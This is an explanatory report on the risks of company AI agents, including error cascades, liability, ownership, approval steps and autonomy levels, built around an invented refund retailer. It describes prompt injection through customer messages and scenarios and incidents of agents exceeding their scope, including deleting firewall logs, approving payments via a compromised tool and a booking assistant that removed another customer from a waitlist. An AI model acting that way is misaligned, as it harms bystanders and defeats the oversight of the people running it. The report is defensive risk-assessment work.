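# Risks of deploying autonomous AI agents in companies: cascading failures, liability, unclear responsibility and lost oversight

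## What AI agents do in companies and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) with software that lets it plan, act, observe the result and repeat. Companies now use agents inside their own systems to answer customers, change program code and pay out refunds. Someone still has to act on a chatbot's mistake, but an agent can act on its own mistake, for example by paying out a refund that is not owed. This creates four kinds of risk for the company: errors that spread through connected systems, legal liability for wrong decisions, unclear responsibility among its own staff, and human oversight that no longer works.

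### How an agent works

In an invented example, a retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The model plans its first step, which is to find the order. It acts by calling the order database, and the software around the model sends the request and returns the answer as text. The model observes that the order is nine days old, plans again, looks up the returns policy, and then either pays the refund or writes a refusal. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) treat this loop of planning, acting and observing as the defining feature of an agent and exclude any system without it. They caution that "plan" describes output that would pass for planning if a person produced it, and implies nothing about understanding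 or intent.

A tool is any program or service the agent can call, such as the order database or the payment system. A permission is what the agent's account is technically able to do, regardless of its instructions. If the retailer's instructions forbid refunds above 100 euros but the account can send 5,000, the permission is 5,000, and the 100-euro limit holds only as long as the model follows its instructions.

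Fixed automation follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance. A refund system, for example, pays if the order is less than thirty days old, and it stops or does something plainly wrong in a case nobody foresaw. An agent chooses its own steps, so it can help a customer who bought two kettles and returned one in the wrong box, but nobody can list in advance everything it might do. Many systems lie in between, with a model carrying out single steps of a sequence that people have fixed. Reid and colleagues call that a workflow, though companies use the word "agent" more loosely.

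Two or more agents form a multi-agent system if they can affect what each other does or knows. The retailer might have one agent read the customer's message, another decide what to do and a third make the payment. Each transfer of work or information from one agent to the next is a handoff. Two agents that edit the same spreadsheet also form a multi-agent system, even if they never communicate directly and the people who installed them never thought of them as a system.

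### Why agents are unlike employees

Much of what companies have learned from managing fallible staff also applies to AI agents. Companies can keep permissions narrow, make sure that nobody both requests and approves a payment, keep records and check their suppliers. Reid and colleagues accept this but also describe where agents and staff are not comparable.

The most obvious difference between AI agents and human employees is speed. Agents act so fast that a failure can spread through several systems before anyone opens the first alert, and work piles up in review processes designed for a human pace. Scale makes this worse, because a company can start a hundred more agents in an afternoon but can't hire a hundred more reviewers that quickly. Companies also often run many copies of one agent, which all share the same flaws. A wrong memo sent to fifty clerks does damage too, but a few of them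 will remember the old rule and ask about it, while fifty copies of one agent will mostly interpret the memo the same way.

Agents are also unreliable in ways that people are not, and the threat of dismissal has no effect on them. They invent answers, lose track of long tasks, respond differently when the wording changes slightly, and often misstate how sure they are, whereas an unsure clerk tends to sound unsure.

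### What companies use agents for, and how much freedom they give them

Very few official statistics on AI use measure agents separately. Between 17% and 20% of American businesses used some kind of AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) puts the share of Canadian businesses using AI at 19.2%. Of those, 28.2% had "virtual agents or chat bots", a category that includes both agents with access to payment systems and programs that only give opening hours. The UK's Office for National Statistics found that about 35% of firms with ten or more staff were using AI in June 2026, but only a tenth of those described their use as extensive.

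For *AI Adoption Research*, Britain's technology ministry (DSIT) surveyed 3,500 firms by telephone between February and May 2025. Of the firms that used AI, 7% used agents, or about one firm in a hundred overall. This is a useful baseline but a poor guide to how many firms use agents in late 2026.

Surveys of executives produce far higher numbers. A note from the Federal Reserve (2026) compares two estimates of AI adoption from the end of 2025, 18% and 78%. The larger one weights firms by employment, so a company with 10,000 staff counts as much as a thousand companies with ten. Weighting explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weighted the Bureau's own survey this way, and the figure rose from 18% to 32%. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to who answers. According to the ONS, a senior executive asked whether the firm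 uses any AI anywhere will say yes more often than people asked about their own part of it.

The same caution applies to the figures on agents, which come mostly from commercial surveys. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than a billion dollars in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year before. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Respondents most often reported agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. The OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) reports that small firms mostly buy off-the-shelf AI and that some are experimenting with agents, but its sample of about 2,000 firms is not representative.

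In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted a small group of people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups (their acknowledgements name ten people) and found two main patterns in how companies use agents. Inside the company, agents help staff write code, do research or arrange meetings, where a person can review the output or, in the case of code, a program can test it. Customer-facing agents do narrow, high-volume jobs. They pull data out of submitted documents, or they answer queries from a handbook and refuse when no source covers the question. Companies seldom connect agents to one another on purpose, except in coding tools, which already start worker agents to share out a task. The assistants of different employees may also interact by accident in a shared document or calendar.

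Earlier and more detailed evidence shows the same pattern. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems and studied 20 cases in depth. Employees were the main users of 52% of the systems and outside customers of 40%. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and in 47% it took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 cases, people had fixed the sequence of tasks, so the agent had some freedom within a step but little over the order of steps. Some agents had read-only access, such as one that wrote bug reports for engineers but could not change the live system. Read-only agents can still leak information, however, and 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data. The sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks, and the data end in November 2025. *Agentic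 AI in Industry* (2026), based on twelve companies, found similar caution. On a scale of autonomy that runs up to level 5, seven companies were at level 1, four at level 2 and one at level 3.

Large companies still tightly restrict their AI agents, at least by executives' own account. In a November 2026 study by the trade publisher PYMNTS, 89% of large American companies used agentic AI, but 78% would limit agents to reading company directories. Only 20% would let them complete tasks with approval or act alone. A company that has had no problems under such limits still knows little about what will happen once it gives agents wider permissions.

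### Four kinds of risk

A cascade is a failure that spreads because later steps accept an earlier error as valid input. Suppose the invented retailer's reading agent takes the delivery date 03/05 to mean 3 May when the customer meant 5 March. The deciding agent finds the purchase inside the returns window and approves the refund, and the paying agent pays it, each doing its own job correctly. An industry leader interviewed in *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026) estimated this risk with a rule of thumb, the probability of error times the number of steps, which works well enough while errors are rare. In a common-cause error, one fault, such as a wrong policy file or a blind spot in a model that many agents share, makes many decisions wrong at once without any handoff between agents.

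Legal liability becomes an issue when an agent's decision harms someone outside the company. For example, if an agent wrongly tells a customer that a faulty heater is out of warranty, and the customer buys a new one, someone may owe that customer money. It could be the deployer, the company that uses the agent in its business, or the vendor, the company that supplied the model or the finished agent. Mohanty lists liability among the contested issues because no settled framework divides responsibility among the companies involved.

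A court can find a company liable even when nobody in the company knows whose job it was to prevent the mistake. Responsibility can be unclear because an agent has no owner, the named person in the company who answers for its actions and limits. It can also be unclear because attribution is missing, meaning the company can't establish which agent caused an outcome and on whose authority it acted. In *The race to deploy an AI workforce faces one important trust gap* (Gerut, 2025), Chandhu Nair, who leads data and AI at the American home-improvement chain Lowe's, said that building the company's agents was like hiring many people "without an HR function" and that responsibility for a failure was "hard to trace". At the invented retailer, customer service writes the returns policy, IT runs the agent and finance holds the account, so when a refund goes wrong, each department can truthfully point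 to another.

Oversight can fail even when an agent must wait for a person's approval. An approval step works only if the reviewer can judge the case, and a reviewer who must clear sixty refunds an hour has one minute for each. She is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, especially when the last two hundred refunds were fine. In the DSIT survey, 84% of the firms using AI reported at least some human checking of its output and only 2% reported none, but the survey did not measure how many errors that checking catches.

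### How one fault can set off all four

Someone at the invented retailer updates the returns policy file and enters a return window of 14 days, although the company's published terms allow 30. Every copy of the deciding agent reads the file and starts to refuse refunds that the company owes. Another agent writes a letter for each refusal and marks the request as closed. When a customer writes again, the reading agent finds a closed request, and the customer gets the same refusal. Some of these customers now have a legal claim against the retailer.

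The retailer does have a reviewer, but she only approves payments above 100 euros, because the managers who set up this step were worried about money going out. Refusals involve no payment, so they never reach her. By the time complaints pile up, customer service, IT, finance and the vendor are all involved, and they take a week to trace the problem to one wrong number.

Not every failure goes through all four stages, and a single agent can harm a customer without any cascade. But the weaknesses make one another worse. When there is no owner, nobody watches the refusal rate, so the error lasts longer and harms more people. Without a record of which agent acted on which file, the company can't give a customer an explanation or press the vendor to share the loss. If the company responds by sending every decision to the reviewer, she may get so many cases that she approves them without reading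 them.

### Risk factors, failures and controls

Reid and colleagues adapt the vocabulary of risk management to AI agents. The risk of a harm depends on its likelihood and severity. A risk factor is a condition of the deployment that makes a failure more likely but is not itself a failure. At the retailer, the single policy file that feeds every copy of the agent is a risk factor, and the company may have used it for months without trouble. The failure is the run of wrong refusals, and the consequences are unpaid customers, legal claims and lost trade.

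Controls act at different points along that chain. Prevention controls, such as a check that blocks any policy file that contradicts the published terms, act between the risk factor and the failure. Recovery controls act between the failure and the consequence. For example, an alarm on the refusal rate is a recovery control if somebody can then reopen the closed claims. Reid and colleagues add assurance activities, which test whether the other controls work, for example by loading a wrong file into a test copy to see whether the alarm goes off. They also add foundational controls, such as logs and agent identities, which the other controls need to function. A risk factor can lead to several failures, and a failure can have several risk factors. One control can also guard against several failures.

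Reid and colleagues do not prescribe a standard set of controls, because the same failure can justify very different controls depending on where it happens. If an agent misreads a date when summarizing a meeting, somebody loses a minute, and a company can reasonably tolerate that now and then. Misreading a date just before a payment costs money every time, so the company may well want a person to approve the payment first.

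## Describing a deployment before judging it

An assessor starts by writing a description of the deployment, because the right controls depend on where a failure would happen. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for evaluating company agents, also puts this step first. The assessor lists the tasks the agent supports, the tasks it must not do, its data and tools, its users, its business owners and the systems it depends on. Two or three pages are enough for a small service. Checking the description against the live system is the hard part, because the people who built it tend to describe what they meant to build.

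### The invented refund service

The fictional retailer handles refunds with four agents in a chain. The intake agent reads the customer's message and finds the order. The policy agent compares the claim with the returns policy and approves or refuses it. The payment agent sends the money, and the records agent writes to the customer, updates the order and closes the request.

The service receives 2,000 refund claims a day with an average value of €60, so customers claim €120,000 a day. Payments of up to €100 go out without approval. About 300 claims a day are larger, and one reviewer has to approve them. These figures are invented.

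### What to write down

The first of the description's nine entries is the purpose. "Handle refunds" is too vague, because an agent could take it to include goodwill vouchers or compensation for an injury. The retailer instead writes that the service decides and pays claims for goods from its online shop under the published returns terms, and that staff handle warranty disputes and injuries. This entry should also explain why the job needs an agent. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand advise organisations to consider other ways to deal with repetitive work, including dropping a low-value process.

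The description then lists the data the agents read and who can write to each source. The retailer's agents read the order database and the policy file, which staff control, and the customer's message, which anyone on the internet can write. A message can contain text that the model treats as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection.

The third entry lists every action the agent's tools allow, one per line. "Manages orders" would be too vague for the records agent, which can send an email, change an order's status and delete an order, although nobody intended it to delete anything.

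The assessor then marks the actions that the company can't undo. The retailer can correct an order record in seconds, but it can't unsend an email, and it can only ask a customer to return a payment. Reid and colleagues treat irreversibility as a separate risk factor, because recovering money or data that has left the organisation depends on cooperation, contracts or courts, which all work at human speed. Some actions also become harder to undo over time. A wrong refusal is easy to reverse on the same day but much harder to repair after the customer has bought a replacement.

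The fifth entry covers accounts and credentials. For each agent, the assessor records which account it uses, what that account can do and who else uses it. The retailer's payment agent uses the finance department's payment account, which can send up to €5,000 at a time. Two clerks also use this account. When several people and programs share an account, no one can tell from the payment log which of them made a payment.

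The sixth entry covers links to other agents, including indirect ones. The intake agent passes a written summary to the policy agent, which passes an order number and an amount to the payment agent. The builders' diagram leaves out an indirect link: the records agent writes to the order database, which the intake agent reads when the customer sends another message. A mistake at the end of the chain can therefore affect the agent at the beginning.

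The assessor notes which model and version each agent uses, who runs it and who can change it without asking. All four of the retailer's agents use the same model from one vendor, which can replace it with a newer version at a few weeks' notice. The description therefore needs a date, and someone has to revise it whenever the model, the tools or the accounts change.

The deployment affects more people than the customers who claim refunds. A wrong entry in the order database can affect a customer who never asked for one, and customer service staff have to deal with the complaints.

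The last entry lists the approval steps, who approves, what that person sees and which actions need no approval. The Five Eyes agencies advise that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs approval. The retailer has one approval step, for payments above €100, and none for refusals. The assessor should also ask whether the limit applies to each payment or to each claim, because a limit per payment would let a €180 refund through without approval as two payments of €90.

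### Permissions and instructions

Of the nine entries, companies most easily get the accounts and the approval steps wrong, because they write down what they told the agent to do. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Autonomy*, call limits that exist only as instructions "soft constraints" and give the example of an agent that is told to update one brand's training materials and also changes another brand's. In their system, a gateway program checks every tool call against the user's permissions, whichever model produced the call.

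The Five Eyes agencies illustrate the same gap with invented scenarios. In one, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its account allows it. In another, a purchasing agent receives broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, which the company checks only once, at the start. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then approve payments, and the logs look normal because the approvals come from a trusted account.

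Some evidence suggests that AI agents often exceed their intended permissions. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 53% of organisations reported that their agents had done so. Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, commissioned the survey, so the exact share deserves little weight.

If the retailer's payment agent follows its instructions, it sends at most €100 at a time without approval, so 2,000 unapproved payments total at most €200,000. The account allows €5,000 per payment, so the same number could total €10 million unless the bank or the payment system also sets a daily limit. An assessor should read the limit from the account's settings and then check in a test copy whether a payment above €100 goes through without approval, for example one of €101.

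Permissions limit the worst case, but instructions still mostly determine how the service behaves on an ordinary day. For example, a €60 refund to someone who isn't owed one is well within the payment agent's permissions, and only the policy file and the instructions guard against it.

### Levels of autonomy

Companies often summarise an agent with a single grade for how independently it works. Such scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote control of undersea equipment. The car industry also has a well-known scale for driving automation.

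ARC itself adopts the scale of Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Their five levels take their names from what the user does:

- Operator (level 1): the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps when asked.
- Collaborator (level 2): both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time.
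- Consultant (level 3): the agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences.
- Approver (level 4): the agent turns to the user only when it can't continue or when an action needs consent.
- Observer (level 5): the user can read the logs and switch the agent off, and nothing else.

A company can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, and can run even a very capable one at level 1. Feng and colleagues illustrate this by describing how one agent, with the same model, tools and request, would work at each level.

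The scale omits much of what a company needs to know, partly on purpose. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that does sums in the background without supervision has high autonomy but can do little harm, while an agent that asks before every step may have access to the whole payment system. The level therefore doesn't show how much damage an agent could do. It also doesn't show whether human approval is an effective check. Feng and colleagues list the rubber-stamping of requests as an open problem at level 4 and point out that an agent needing only a simple approval can be about as risky as one needing none.

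The scale is also harder to apply to a service than to a personal assistant. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another agent. In the refund service, the user is the customer, who doesn't supervise anything. The reviewer isn't the user, and the payment agent's immediate user is the policy agent. A company could truthfully describe the payment agent as "level 4, with an approver" even if the approver is a program running on the same model.

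A single grade also fails because the payment agent needs a person's approval for refunds above €100 and acts alone below that. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) offers a scale that fits this case better, although it is part of one control scheme and is not presented as universal. At A0 an agent only observes, at A1 it can propose an action, at A2 it can act after approval, at A3 it can act alone within set limits, and at A4 it can also delegate to other agents. The payment agent is at A2 for large refunds and at A3 for small ones. The description should therefore give the level for each action next to its permission.

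### Who governs the other agents

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by who sets the rules for the agents. In singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can change or stop any of them. In federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, as on a marketplace. Each organisation controls its own agents, and the operator or the agreed rules must cover everything else. In an open environment, nobody governs the whole, and a company should assume that any outside agent may be hostile.

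Company boundaries are only a rough guide to which setting applies. Reid and colleagues count a division or team as an organisation if it governs its own agents, so two departments with different interests can be in the federated setting. In their account, buying from a vendor doesn't move a company out of the singular setting, because the company and the vendor that runs its model jointly deploy one agent.

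It would be a mistake to place the retailer in the singular setting just because it governs all four of its agents. If a customer asks an AI assistant to get a refund for a kettle and the assistant writes the claim, an agent that the retailer doesn't govern becomes part of the system. This happens without any change by the retailer, and the message looks like any other. Reid and colleagues warn about this mistake in classifying services built for human customers. The setting is federated if customers log in and can be relied on to keep to the terms of use, and open if anyone can send a claim by email.

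The retailer's managers designed their controls assuming that customers get tired. A person whose claim fails may write once more and give up, but an assistant could send forty versions in a night until one succeeds.

An outside agent can also act on a company's systems directly. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a customer had used to book gym classes. The assistant changed the gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user had not explicitly approved that method. This could happen even if the gym used no agents itself, and the customer who lost a place had no connection to the assistant.

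Companies can sometimes tell when they are dealing with an agent. Reid and colleagues mention Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets a merchant see that an agent made a purchase. A refund claim sent by email has no such marker, so the retailer should assume that some of its 2,000 daily claims come from agents.

### Questions about risk factors

Reid and colleagues list risk factors for each setting and the conditions under which they apply, which an assessor can turn into questions. The factors are cumulative, so a company in an open environment has to answer all the questions.

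| Question | Setting where it first arises | The invented retailer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do agents pass each other free text? | Singular | Yes, from intake to policy |
| Does anything compare the final result with the original request? | Singular | No, each agent checks only its own step |
| Do several agents share a model or a prompt? | Singular | Yes, all four share a model |
| When one agent gives another work, does the second check the authority for it? | Singular | No, the payment agent pays what the policy agent approves |
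| Does one record show a whole case? | Singular | No, there are four separate logs |
| Do agents decide faster than people can review? | Singular | Yes, a person sees at most 300 of 2,000 claims |
| Could an outside agent use the same word with another meaning? | Federated | Yes, "delivered" may mean left with a neighbour |
| Can an agent reach new tools or sites while it works? | Federated | Yes, intake opens links to customers' photos |
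| Can an agent commit the company to something it can't cancel alone? | Federated | Yes, payments |
| Can the company find out who is on the other side? | Open | Not for claims by email |

The answers show where to look first, and the first three bear directly on how far an error can spread. However, a deployment can have a risk factor without having failed, and Reid and colleagues describe their list as selective.

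### Agents that nobody approved

A description can cover only the agents that someone knows about, and staff also install their own without approval. Canale and Soulis (2026) explain in *Detecting Shadow AI* why this is more serious with agents than with chatbots. An employee who pastes text into a chatbot may leak it, but an agent on her laptop acts with her privileges and may leave behind unapproved scripts and automations. If one of the retailer's finance clerks installs an agent to help with a backlog, it could use the same payment account as the official payment agent.

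Most of the 2026 figures on how common unknown AI agents are come from companies that sell protection against them. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents in their systems. The security company Token Security commissioned the survey, which questioned 418 IT and security professionals online in January, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. The announcement overstates the finding. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* reports that 82% had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, which includes companies that found one and removed it. A more revealing result is that 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see the agents on their network.

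SecureWorld's *Shadow AI's Next Act* describes a second vendor survey, in which 51% of organisations were not confident they knew of all their agents. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI agents* (2026) reports that 29% of employees have used unapproved agents for work. But according to SecurityBrief UK, that figure comes from a survey of more than 1,700 data security professionals, who are not representative of employees in general.

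Unlike the surveys, *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) found no evidence of unapproved agents. It is based on interviews with senior staff at 27 Australian communications, energy and water companies between December 2025 and April 2026. All but one company reported unapproved use of AI, and some interviewees estimated that 80% or 90% of staff did this, but this was mostly people using public chatbots. These companies are cautious and heavily regulated, and senior managers may not know what is on a developer's laptop, so the result doesn't refute the surveys. It does suggest that companies shouldn't assume that unapproved AI use means unapproved agents. Many companies probably have at least one unapproved agent, but there is no sound estimate of how many they have or what those agents can access.

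Finding agents is difficult. Canale and Soulis point out that a network monitor shows only an encrypted connection, a list of installed products misses a home-made script, and an agent that contacts a remote service and runs commands behaves much like an ordinary software installer. Their detector checks which service a program connects to. On a test computer with 12 artificial agents, it detected each one in most runs and raised no false alarms on lookalike programs, while two rules that relied on behaviour alone flagged every lookalike. It detected an agent that ran only occasionally in about one scan in three. The test was small, but it suggests that a single clean scan is weak evidence that no agent is present.

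A company can also acquire agents without installing them, when a supplier adds AI features to software the company already uses. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues list this among the main ways unapproved AI weakens security. An assessor should therefore ask about recent software updates as well as new purchases.

### The Five Eyes guidance

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a register of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent not on it. They divide the risks into five groups: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, the structure of connected systems, and unclear accountability. The guidance covers cybersecurity, and its advice on legal liability is little more than that organisations should define liability in their policies.

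The agencies' central recommendation is that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this rules out the retailer's service, which reads customers' personal data and sends money. The agencies set no threshold for "low-risk". A single €60 refund may seem minor, but the policy agent makes 2,000 of these decisions a day from one file. The agencies also describe safeguards for high-stakes actions, such as agreement between several agents plus human approval, which suggests that they expect some organisations to go further than they recommend.

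They also advise companies to start small and widen an agent's access in stages. The retailer could first let the agents prepare every refund while a person approves each payment. At one minute per claim, that would take about 33 hours of staff time a day, so the managers will soon want to know how many of these approvals they can safely drop.

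## Estimating how far an error will spread between agents

Before the hypothetical retailer drops any approvals, its managers need to know how many wrong decisions the agents will make without those approvals. They can work out part of the answer with simple arithmetic. The rest depends on whether the agents make mistakes independently or at the same time, and on what each agent does with a mistake it receives from the previous one.

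### Errors that happen separately

Suppose that each of the four agents handles 99% of claims correctly, that their errors are independent, and that no agent corrects another's mistake. The probability that all four agents handle a claim correctly is 0.99⁴, or 96.1%, so about 79 of the 2,000 claims a day go wrong. Mohanty's rule of thumb gives 80 (2,000 × 4 × 1%). The rule overestimates failures in long chains. Over 50 steps, it gives a failure rate of 50%, when the correct figure is about 40%.

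The result depends heavily on the assumed 99% accuracy per agent, which a real company would have to measure. At 98%, about 155 claims a day go wrong, and at 95%, 371 do. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If staff check 300 of one agent's decisions and find three errors, the observed rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. If that range holds for all four agents, the service makes between 16 and about 220 wrong decisions a day.

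A check at the end of the chain that catches 80% of the wrong results leaves about 16 a day. If all of these were undeserved refunds of average size, they would cost the retailer about €950 a day. Having staff approve every refund would cost roughly the same, at 33 hours a day and €28 an hour, and human reviewers miss errors too. If the check also wrongly stops 2% of the correct claims, someone has to look at about 38 of those a day on top of the 63 real errors.

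### One fault behind many errors

The calculation changes when the errors have a common cause. Suppose the retailer stops accepting returns of sale goods after 14 days, but nobody updates the policy file. The policy agent reads the outdated file and approves 200 refunds a day that the company no longer owes. That costs €12,000 a day, or €60,000 if five days pass before anyone notices.

An error in the shared policy file deserves more of an assessor's attention than the 79 separate errors. Separate errors occur at a fairly steady rate, so the retailer can budget for them, and the final check removes most of them. But a check that reads the same policy file will pass all 200 refunds. An alarm on the approval rate may not go off either, because the agents are approving exactly what they approved last month. The loss depends almost entirely on how soon a person outside the chain notices, and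 customers rarely report refunds they weren't owed.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They had six kinds of agent team answer questions by combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, using three open models of different sizes. When they put an error into the input that all the agents shared, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. Accuracy fell by only about 2 to 4 points when they gave the error to a single agent. The most accurate model still lost 21 to 33 points to a shared error. Some teams were already poor at the task (one was right 38% of the time before the error and 8% after it), so the exact figures won't carry over to refunds, but the gap between shared and local errors is wide enough to matter.

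The retailer's four agents share a model, which can also be a common cause of their errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents on the same model made forecasting errors with a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. A group of N agents whose errors have correlation ρ is worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, so ten agents are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. The ten agents together were right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one agent alone (70.2%).

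### What the next agent does with a mistake

*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) follows one false number through four agents that write a financial analysis. The first agent reports a cost of $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The second calculates a yearly increase of 8.3% from it, the third writes a passage about rising costs and supply chains, and the fourth, a reviewer, approves the passage. The reviewer had no source documents, so it could only check the text for internal consistency. Errors like this also become harder to detect at later stages, with GPT-4o catching 72.0% of them at the first stage and 50.9% at the fourth.

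Agents that summarise their own work lose evidence in a similar way. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that an agent can check its log when something doesn't match, but after enough summaries only the conclusion survives, and the next agent treats it as given. At the retailer, once the intake agent has turned "03/05" into "3 May", the policy agent can't tell that the date was ambiguous.

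Later agents seldom correct the errors they receive. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, ran 673 multiple-choice questions through chains of three agents, in which a planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on it and a critic reviewed it. The repair rate, or how often an agent corrected an error from the previous stage, ranged from 1.3% to 10% for executors and from 2.7% to 5.2% for critics, depending on the model. Agents also changed correct answers to wrong ones at rates of up to 1.9%.

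Most unrepaired failures began with a flawed first plan. The choice of planner mattered a great deal. On questions from school and university entrance exams, the best model made a wrong first plan in about 7% of cases and the worst in about 40%. But Barrak's rule for assigning blame probably overstates the planner's part, because it counts a failure as the planner's whenever all three agents are wrong, even if the question was so hard that the other two would have failed even without seeing a bad plan.

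Some chains reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 experiments in which two or more agents refined an answer in turn. In chains of three, a score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the agents seem to have removed some correct material. The result was probably better than in *The Hallucination Snowball* partly because every agent saw the original request and the earlier answers, while the reviewer in that study saw only the finished text. The errors also arose naturally, and a model's own loose statements may be easier for it to drop than a specific false figure.

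How far an error spreads also depends on the kind of work. Reid and colleagues point out that errors in software surface quickly because a program can test the result, whereas in long-term planning early errors compound over every later step. Refunds lie somewhere in between, because a program can compare a delivery date with the order record but can't check whether a kettle was broken.

Teams of agents can also fail in ways other than inheriting a mistake. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of agent teams at work in seven software frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and missing or wrong verification. According to Meiklejohn's summary in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026), the most frequent types were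 repeating a step (15.7%), acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%) and not recognising when to stop (12.4%). At the retailer, a repeated step could mean paying the same refund twice. The 0.99⁴ calculation covers such failures only if staff count them when they measure each agent's accuracy.

### A formula for the spread

When agents read one another's output over several rounds, multiplying their accuracies no longer works. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, use a formula much like those for the spread of an infection. It follows one false claim, such as a wrong delivery date:

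sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) · sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β · aᵢⱼ · sⱼ(t))]

- sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i relies on the false claim in round t.
- β is the probability that an agent adopts the claim after reading it in one other agent's output.
- δ is the rate at which agents drop the claim from one round to the next, because they correct themselves, forget it or meet an outside check.
- aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads the output of agent j, and 0 if it doesn't. The table of all these values is the matrix A.
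- ∏ⱼ means multiplying the brackets for all the agents j whose output agent i reads.

The first part of the formula is the probability that an agent already relied on the claim and kept it. The second is the probability that the agent did not already rely on the claim, multiplied by the probability that at least one message it read was enough to make it adopt the claim.

This example uses four agents that all read one another, with the values that Xie and colleagues fitted to networks of this kind, β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. At the start, one agent relies on the false claim, so the average probability of relying on it is 25%. After one round, the first agent still relies on it with probability 1 − 0.025 = 0.975, and each of the others has read it once and adopts it with probability 0.37. The average is then (0.975 + 3 × 0.37) / 4, or about 52%. After a second round, in which the agents also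 read the claim in one another's output, the average is about 76%.

While few agents rely on the claim, the formula multiplies the average each round by roughly 1 − δ + βρ(A). Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A (its largest absolute eigenvalue), which measures how strongly the links feed back into one another. The claim spreads if the factor is above 1, that is, when βρ(A) > δ. For four fully linked agents ρ(A) is 3, so βρ(A) is 1.11 and the factor is 2.085, which takes the average from 25% to 52% as above. Better self-correction alone could not stop this, because δ can't exceed 1 and so can't reach 1.11. The company would have to remove links or make agents less ready to adopt what they read.

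The condition can mislead in a one-way chain, such as the one in the diagram of the retailer's service. No message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ(A) = 0 and the condition indicates no growth, but an error can still travel down the chain. With the fitted value for chains, β = 0.92, a wrong date from the intake agent reaches the policy agent with probability 0.92, the payment agent with probability 0.85 and the records agent with probability 0.78.

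That diagram leaves out the link back to the intake agent through the order database. In practice, this link closes the loop and raises ρ(A) to 1. The condition becomes 0.92 > 0.005, and a wrong entry can circulate again with each new message.

Xie and colleagues tested how accidental errors spread by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions in six widely used frameworks for building agent teams. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even where some agents were reviewers or quality testers. In two frameworks where a central agent coordinates the others, an error planted in the central agent reached all the agents, while an error planted in an outlying agent reached only 9.7% of them in one framework and 15.9% in the other. The retailer has no central agent, but its policy file is in a similar position because every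 copy of the policy agent reads it.

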